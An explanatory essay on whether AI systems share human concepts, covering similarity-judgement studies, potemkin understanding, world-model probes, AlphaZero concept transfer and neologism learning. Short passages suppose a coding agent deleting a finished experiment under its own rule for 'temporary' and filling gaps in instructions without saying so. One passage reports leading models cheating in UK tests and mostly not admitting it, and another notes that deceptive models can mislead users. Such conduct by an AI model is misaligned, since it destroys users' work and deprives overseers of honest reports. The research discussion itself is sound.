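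They tested the models on new human judgements at three levels. The table shows how often the models chose the same odd one out as most people did.

| Type of trio | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things at the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

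The models improved most on the broad comparisons. They scored higher than people there because the right answer was the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. One model had placed pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but training moved them closer to other animals.

The models' uncertainty also matched people's hesitation more closely. For broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. When the models learned a category from a single example, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on a set of pictures that vision models often misclassify rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. So human-like grouping can make a model more reliable, at least at recognising pictures, but the study did not test agents that act on what they recognise.

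### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Many studies adjust a model to fit human data before they measure how human-like it is. The adjustment can create the similarity that the researchers then report. Suppose the household machine stores two numbers for each item:

| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Kind of animal | 13 | 12 | 10 | 0 |

To compare two items, the machine adds the difference in the first row to 0.01 times the difference in the second. This produces its earlier ranking, which has a correlation of 0.37 with people's. If a researcher instead multiplies the first difference by 0.01 and the second by 1, the ranking matches people's exactly, and the correlation is 1. The machine had all the information needed to match people's ranking, but without the researcher's multipliers it still groups by household.

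Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such fitting can identify the right model when the researchers know which one is right. They used 20 vision models and a common kind of fit that can reweight and mix all of a model's features. For a model with 500 features, that means 250,000 adjustable numbers. The test had four steps:

1. Fit every model to 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgements, and make its choices as variable as people's.
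2. Pick one of the fitted models and have it generate artificial judgements.
3. Return all 20 models to their original state and fit each of them to the artificial judgements.
4. Check which one best predicts further artificial judgements, about pictures it wasn't fitted to.

If the method works, it should pick the model that generated the data. Guessing would pick that model 5% of the time. The method picked it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. More data of the same kind would probably not solve the problem, because the improvement had levelled off.

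The errors were systematic. One model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, often fit the data best even when another model had generated it. Giving every model the same number of adjustable parameters didn't help. With ten more models in the comparison, the success rate levelled off near 70%.

Avitan and Golan attribute much of the confusion between models to how far fitting moves a model from its original state. Models that started out unlike people had to change a lot, and other models then often predicted their artificial judgements better than they could themselves. A less flexible fit made the right model easier to identify, but made all the models worse at predicting human judgements. On the human data, the most flexible fit brought several models close to the best possible score, and none was significantly better than all the others.

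The percentages depend on the set of models, and the simulations cover only this task. Real studies are harder because the human mind is not among the candidates, so the best-fitting model is at most the closest of those tested.

The objection matters less for some of the other results. A plain rank correlation has nothing to adjust. Studdiford and colleagues could rotate and resize a model's map but not stretch it in one direction, so they couldn't have turned a household grouping into an animal one. Du and colleagues fitted each system's dimensions to its own choices. Muttenthaler and colleagues did fit their teacher model flexibly to human judgements, but its purpose was to produce useful training data, which it could do without working like a human mind.

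Avitan and Golan recommend testing items on which the candidate models disagree. For the household machine, the trio of dog, cat and sofa is useless because the sofa is the odd one out whether the items are grouped by household or by kind of animal. Given a dog, a wolf and a cat, the machine picks the wolf as the odd one out, while people pick the cat.

### Comparing concepts one at a time

A newer approach breaks a model's representation into separate features and compares those. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers treat each feature as a concept and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, though some features may not match any human concept.

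In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish two things that researchers have called concept alignment. "Translation" means that one model's representation can be converted into another's through their lists of features. "Concept consistency" means that the features match one to one. To test consistency, the team finds the features that identify a category in one model, then checks whether the corresponding features identify it in the other. The table shows results for vision models. A score of 0 means no alignment.

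| What the autoencoders learned to match | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation only | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency only | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Neither good translation nor good consistency led to the other. Similarly, a translator can convey a sentence's meaning in another language even if few of its words have exact equivalents.

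These scores compare models with each other, not with people, but Dhimoila and colleagues also ran a small check in which eight of their colleagues and relatives completed 2,063 trials. Each trial showed pictures that strongly activated one feature in one model, next to two sets of pictures from a second model, one for the corresponding feature and one for a random feature. Guessing would pick the corresponding set 50% of the time. People picked it in 51.7% of trials when the features had not been trained to match, 58.6% when the benchmark rated the match as poor and 66.5% when it rated the match as good.

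So the benchmark captures something people can see, but participants missed a third of the matches it rated as good. Results varied much more between features than between participants. The check tests whether people see a likeness between two models' features, which they could do without using either feature as a concept themselves.

### Why a new case can still divide them

Similar grouping helps with some new cases. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which a program started with about 21 words matched to pictures and had to match two new words to two new pictures. It compared how each new item related to the ones already matched, and was right about 80% of the time. They also warn that shared structure may reflect the human conditions under which all such data arise. The similarity may not continue where those conditions give no guidance.

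The main difficulty is that different rules can produce the same grouping. The developer and her agent may use different rules for "temporary", for example:

| Folder | Her rule: a program can make it again | The agent's rule: unchanged for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Build files | Yes | Yes |
| Image cache | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | No | No |
| Customer records | No | No |
| Finished experiment | No | Yes |

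The two rules group the first four folders identically, so no similarity test on those folders could tell the rules apart. The fifth folder belongs with the source code under her rule but with the build files under the agent's.

Including the experiment in a larger test might not reveal the problem either. A hundred folders make 4,950 pairs, and any one folder appears in only 99 of them, or 2%. If she and the agent disagree only about those pairs, the overall correlation could still be very high, and it can't show whether the disagreement concerns the one folder that matters.

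A user and an agent can agree completely about how similar things are and still disagree about what to delete. Both might rank folders in the same order, from most to least like a typical temporary folder, but the user would delete the first two and the agent the first three. Their similarity judgements don't show where each of them draws the boundary of the concept. These judgements also record how a model answers when asked to compare things, and a model that can answer questions about a concept, or even define it, may still fail to apply it.

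## Can a machine explain a concept correctly without sharing it?

Suppose the developer asks her agent what "temporary" means, and it answers that a temporary file is one a program can make again. If a colleague said this, she would expect him to leave the finished experiment alone, because people who can state a rule can usually apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the same answer from a machine doesn't justify the same expectation.

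### Why a few questions can test a person

An exam contains only a tiny share of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work anyway because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Many tests of language models reuse questions from human exams. Those questions are a valid test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

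To make this precise, let an interpretation *f* of a concept give 1 to every case it counts as valid and 0 to every other case. The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and F is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which

if *f* is in F and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly must have understood it. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers them all correctly but misinterprets the concept in other cases. Each case it gets wrong is called a potemkin, after the villages that were supposedly only facades.

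Suppose people believe either the correct 5-7-5 rule for haiku or the incorrect 5-8-5 rule, while a model accepts any three-line poem whose middle line has an odd number of syllables.

| Syllables per line | Correct rule | People's mistake | Model's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5 | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-9-5 | Not a haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku |

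Each of the first two poems is a keystone, because any person who judges it correctly must have the right rule. The model judges both correctly but wrongly accepts the third, which makes that poem a potemkin.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that they didn't when asked about its own lines. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

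To find out how common such cases are, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly:

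potemkin rate = wrong answers about using the concept / all answers about using it

For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, they doubled this figure so that 1 means no better than chance.

| Task | What the model had to do | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 28% |
| Generate | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
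| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

Some of these errors may not be misunderstandings. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory question in the generation task, but those questions could include demanding conditions, such as a payoff table in which no number appears twice. A model can understand the concept and still break such a condition.

For psychological biases, the models were better at writing examples than at classifying them. At most 27% of the examples they wrote were wrong, but they disagreed with the majority view of three psychologists on 31% to 41% of judgements about real posts from a Reddit forum. The majority view was treated as the right answer, although whether a stranger is "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion.

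### What incoherence adds

An error rate can't show whether a model has a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. The difference matters to a user, who could learn to work around a consistent mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate query, whether its own text was an example. Their score is

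incoherence = 2 × share of cases in which the model contradicts itself

A model that always wrote 5-8-5 poems and always called them haiku would score 0, even though every poem was wrong. A model that wrote ten perfect haiku and then rejected three of them would score 0.6.

A second test also has models grade themselves, but on a wider range of subjects:

1. The model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark.
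2. It writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It writes another version of each answer with a subtle error in it.
4. In separate queries, it grades both versions.

The researchers count a failure when the model rejects an answer it meant to be right or accepts one it meant to be wrong. In one case, a model correctly answered that people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly called them third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

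The table shows some of the results. Both scores are doubled, so 1 again means chance.

| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate from self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.62 |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the second score a lower bound, because the test misses cases in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But models misgraded only 31% of cases, so the score of 0.62 is not the minimum share they misunderstood. The test can also overcount misunderstandings. Models were told to accept an answer only if all the reasoning was completely correct, so a strict grader might reject a sound answer over a missing step.

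This strictness might help explain why models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did no better in the self-grading test even though they contradicted themselves least about their own examples. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out this oddity.

### Would people pass the same test?

The LessWrong post also objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams without understanding them. If so, defining a concept doesn't prove understanding even in people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it is failing in a way that people do too. Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter test of understanding, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This answers the complaint that a definition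 alone is too easy a test. But nobody gave the benchmark to people, so it shows that models often fail to use concepts they can define, not that they do so more often than people. The post suggests that people would probably do better.

The post is less convincing on scaling. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification error rate, but the post halves all three rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%, arguing that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The error rates for generating and editing were 40%. For classification, both the halved and doubled rates are useful. The halved rate, 28%, is the share of answers that a user relying on them will find wrong. The doubled rate measures how much of the possible advantage over guessing the models lost, which was more than half, since a coin would get 50% wrong.

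Another objection is that the formal definition treats understanding as all-or-nothing. Under that definition, a model that judges 999 poems correctly and one incorrectly has only potemkin understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cognitive abilities come in degrees, among people too, and that it is wrong to select a model's failures and dismiss its successes. The potemkin rate partly avoids this problem because it measures how often a model fails. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models' understanding in use as real but uneven, and compares potemkins to the "knowing-doing gap", in which an agent knows what to do but does not do it.

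### Tests on newer models

The original study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results for the whole benchmark on the leading models of late 2026. Related tests suggest that some of the gap has closed.

The newest models can be very good at applying a definition they have just read, but this ability still varies between models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-6 Astra followed a new meaning stated in the prompt on 99.8% of 1,244 questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%.

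Contradictions were still common in models from late 2025. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, most of them newer, write something to a specification and then judge whether the result met it. The average score, converted to the earlier incoherence scale, was 0.11 for examples of a concept and 0.33 for non-examples. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14 and 0.31. These figures are close to the earlier average of 0.22, though the concepts were different. Some of the contradictions may come from a tendency to say yes, which the researchers could not fully separate from inconsistent use of a concept.

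A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Mancoridis and Hitzig also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Across the models, the more consistent ones repeated more of these mistakes, but within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. With only ten models, the link could have many causes, but it fits the haiku example, since a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

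The size of the gap also depends on how researchers question the model. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable answers. On one type of problem, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 higher at judging than at listing, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 higher. In another comparison, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and its gap almost disappeared.

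Newer models can also be poor judges of definitions, including those in software engineering, the field coding agents work in. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or swapping some words. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 75% of the correct definitions and 37% of the false ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. GPT-5.2 accepted 33% of the correct definitions and 4% of the false ones, a gap of 29 points.

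These low scores partly reflect the test. The prompt did not specify the standard for a "correct" definition, and many of GPT-5.2's wrong rejections were coherent but too strict. Some of the mistakes still matter to users. When a definition left out a necessary phrase, a model sometimes supplied it in its own explanation and accepted the definition as complete. An agent might similarly fill a gap in a developer's instruction without telling her.

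### Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the law?

A model can also seem to understand something because it predicts it well. In the 17th century, Kepler found patterns that predicted where planets would be, and Newton later found the law of gravitation that explained those patterns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts planets' positions, as Kepler did, has learned Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

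By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

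A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model given only positions may not be able to work out the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the model two true force values from each test system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal the masses, but its formula was also wrong.

Their more general test, the inductive bias probe, examines what a model assumes when it has little data. The researchers repeatedly train it on small, made-up tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. They then check new cases:

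respects state = how often it gives the same answer when the state is the same

distinguishes state = 1 − how often it gives the same answer when the state differs

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on the board game Othello nearly always predicted legal moves, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62, lower than the 0.71 and 0.84 scored by a model with no Othello training. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models seem to have learned enough about the board to find legal moves, which was all their training required.

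The orbit and Othello models were small and specialised. A brief test also covered three general models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor, although such models can readily state Newton's law. However, the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models first had to recognise that the law applied. All three are now old, and current models may do better.

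### How much an explanation is worth

A correct explanation is good evidence of understanding only if someone without the concept would be unlikely to give it. Suppose half of all people understand a rule. Of those who do, 90% can state it, and so can 10% of those who don't, because they have memorised it. The chance that a person who states the rule correctly understands it is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

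Now suppose half of all models also understand the rule, but models have been trained on so many definitions that 99% of those that understand it can state it, and so can 90% of those that don't. A correct statement then raises the chance that a model understands the rule from 50% to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but they show how the same words can be strong evidence of understanding from a person and weak evidence from a machine. The calculation doesn't depend on how well the machine phrases its answer.

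The developer would therefore learn more by asking her agent which folders in a list are temporary than by asking what the word means, as long as the list includes one that plausible rules would classify differently, such as the folder with the finished experiment. Asking the agent to check its own list could reveal a contradiction, but not a mistake it makes consistently. She can also put her own definition in the prompt, which the newest models would probably follow, but the agent would still have to work out for itself that no program can remake the finished experiment.

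## Can people learn concepts that a machine found by itself?

The developer has her own concept of "temporary", so she can at least ask her agent what it means by the word. But a model may also make distinctions that people have no word for. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised him and the commentators. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people still haven't identified.

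Chess is a good place to look for concepts that a machine found by itself, because people have studied it for centuries and can measure who plays better. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They later published the study in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

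### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers, and one of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them. They represent a concept as a direction in this space, which means a list of weights *v*, one for each number *z*. A position's score for the concept is

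score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ

They find the weights in three steps:

1. Choose positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
2. Record the continuation that AlphaZero considers best and a worse one that it also explored. Skip the pair if AlphaZero rates them about equally, because its choice may be arbitrary.
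3. Find weights that give the best continuation the higher score at every step, while keeping the weights small and mostly zero. If the point of the plan is to avoid something, the best continuation should have the lower score.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (2, 5, 1) in the best continuation and (2, 1, 4) at the same step of the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the best continuation a score of 5 and the worse one a score of 1, so they could represent the concept. But the weights (0, 0, −1) could too, because they give scores of −1 and −4. Schut and colleagues therefore add worse continuations that branch off at later moves, so that fewer sets of weights fit.

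This procedure produces many directions. The researchers used two filters to remove those that represent ideas people already know or ideas that apply to only one position.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another AI. For each direction, the researchers found further positions in which the same weights separated AlphaZero's best continuation from a worse one, and used these "prototypes" as examples of the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

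The second filter looks for concepts that are new to people. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network, then measured how well they could rebuild each direction from the patterns in each set:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

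Both filters can let through the wrong concepts. A concept that an earlier AlphaZero can learn may still be too hard for people. The novelty score compares games, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could look new. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is hard to establish, partly because their method doesn't describe the concepts in words.

In one example position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would attack at once, but AlphaZero starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

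### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts. They gave each player a different set of three or four concepts. In the first phase, the players solved about four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

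| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper's figure of 6 points for the fourth player's change apparently doesn't account for the second set having one fewer puzzle.) Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before they saw AlphaZero's moves and 47% afterwards.

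All four players improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse. The results for individual concepts are somewhat stronger evidence. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. However, calculating the standard error in the usual way from these counts gives at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the paper suggests.

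Even a real improvement might not come from learning the concepts. No control group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so practice could account for some of the gain. The players may also have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the natural-looking move. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely for top players, who routinely search for unusual ideas. But these players missed three-quarters of the first puzzles, so even a general hint might have helped them.

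A better control group would see AlphaZero's continuations for unrelated positions. If these players improved just as much on the test puzzles, the gain would have little to do with the particular concepts. The researchers made this comparison with their AI student but not with the grandmasters. They call the human study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

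### Whether they learned the same concept

Even if the players learned something specific from the examples, it could differ from what AlphaZero uses, just as two rules for "temporary" can agree on the first four folders and disagree on the fifth.

It is hard to say what concept two of the puzzles share. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. In the other, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two positions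 have in common.

The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. The player might have learned AlphaZero's concept, or a simpler rule that could lead to the same moves, such as "improve your pieces before you attack". The 2023 preprint counted a right move with wrong reasoning as wrong, which excludes some lucky guesses, but a player can give good reasons for a move without having AlphaZero's concept.

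To tell whether players learned the simpler rule or AlphaZero's concept, researchers would need to test them on positions where the two recommend different moves. They would also need positions where the concept doesn't apply. Every test puzzle was an example of one of the concepts, so a player who used a concept too often would not have lost points for it.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment in a simpler setting that did have a control group. Successive generations of people, with eight participants per generation, learned a task from earlier players. In 15 populations the first learners could learn from machines, and another 15 populations contained only people. People who could learn directly from the machines earned about 405 more points than those in the human-only populations. Three generations later,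 the lead was about 229 points (95% interval 72 to 407).

People can therefore learn a strategy from a machine and pass it on. But this strategy involved deliberately accepting losses, which people could put into words, so the experiment doesn't show that they can learn a concept they have no words for.

### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words for concepts that machines find by themselves. An exact account of everything a network computes is too detailed to use, and a statement such as "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict much, so a useful word needs a level of detail between the two. A new word may also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. If researchers find a part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and call it "sentiment", they may stop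 checking how it differs from what people mean by the word.

One objection to coining new words is that people can already describe anything in existing words, if necessary at length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are hard to combine, whereas a short word like "house" combines easily into "houseboat" and "courthouse". They accept that a word only lets people refer to a concept, and that people still have to learn what it means.

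Training such a word into a language model takes three steps:

1. Add a word to the model's vocabulary, with its own list of numbers (its "embedding").
2. Write prompts that contain the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the word's embedding until the model favours the first kind of response, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

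Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In the first tests, two of the new words taught Google's model Gemma human concepts. One made it meet requests for a minimum length much more often, and the other made its answers more varied. When asked for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The second word raised that chance substantially.

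The researchers trained a third word, meant to capture what Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each question, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. In one case, Gemma responded to a request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe by refusing to give unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest, which is a small hint about how it judges answers. The researchers would also have to test the ordinary word "good" to find out whether the new word captured anything more.

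Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, ran fuller tests with seven words for simple concepts such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. They measured

share of gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. For "single-sentence", Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing answers down to about two sentences.

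The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and had a stronger model summarise its replies. To check each summary, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. The summaries closed 83% of the gap on average, so Gemma could often describe what it had learned, although its training had included no descriptions. It did worse with a word that made it say "like" more often. The summary of that word closed only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed all of it.

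A description that works on a model may mean nothing to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". A person who read that the new word meant "lack" would probably not expect short answers. A description can therefore pass the check by controlling the model without helping anyone understand it.

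Most of these words named concepts people already have words for. One exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. This shows that a word can carry an unfamiliar concept from one machine to another. Neither paper tested whether people could learn such a concept.

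### Having the model do the teaching

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves, but they couldn't ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. It would track what the user knows and misunderstands, much like the robots that estimate a user's model before explaining a surprise. It would use this information to choose explanations and offer help before the user asks. The user would in turn form a better mental model of the machine.

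In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play. It introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", designs puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions.

Kim and colleagues suggest testing the learner by asking her to apply the concept to new cases and comparing her answers with the machine's. The developer would talk with her agent about which folders it treats as temporary, then classify a list of new folders herself. This is the simulatability test again, with a lesson in place of a written explanation. Where researchers can't find out the machine's answer, they could measure the learner's performance instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

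Kim and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- A conversation may leave out important behaviour, so it can't provide a complete explanation.
- A deceptive model may mislead the user. For high-stakes safety work, they recommend methods that inspect the model's internal workings.
- Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does. They compare it to native speakers, who can form correct sentences but often can't explain the grammar.
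- The model's picture of the user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.
- The user's replies are part of the method, so every conversation is different and experiments are expensive and hard to repeat.

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes similar criticisms, adding that a model's false statements may be a particular problem when it describes its own limitations.

The proposal depends on models cooperating. Kim and colleagues argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, open deception, so researchers should use the opportunity while it lasted. That assumption looks weaker now that leading models have cheated in the UK's tests and mostly not admitted it. One of the proposal's own ideas might help, which is to change a model's internal activity while it explains itself and then check whether its explanation fits the change.

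To reduce the cost of experiments, Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development. The models may be poor substitutes, as the AI judges were in Hong and Roth's study. A lesson that works on a model could also rely on machine-only synonyms like "lack".

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this kind of teaching on people. Such a test would need a control group that spends the same time studying examples of the model's behaviour without talking to it. It should also measure learners' confidence, because an hour with a patient and fluent teacher could easily make the developer more confident in her predictions without making them more accurate.
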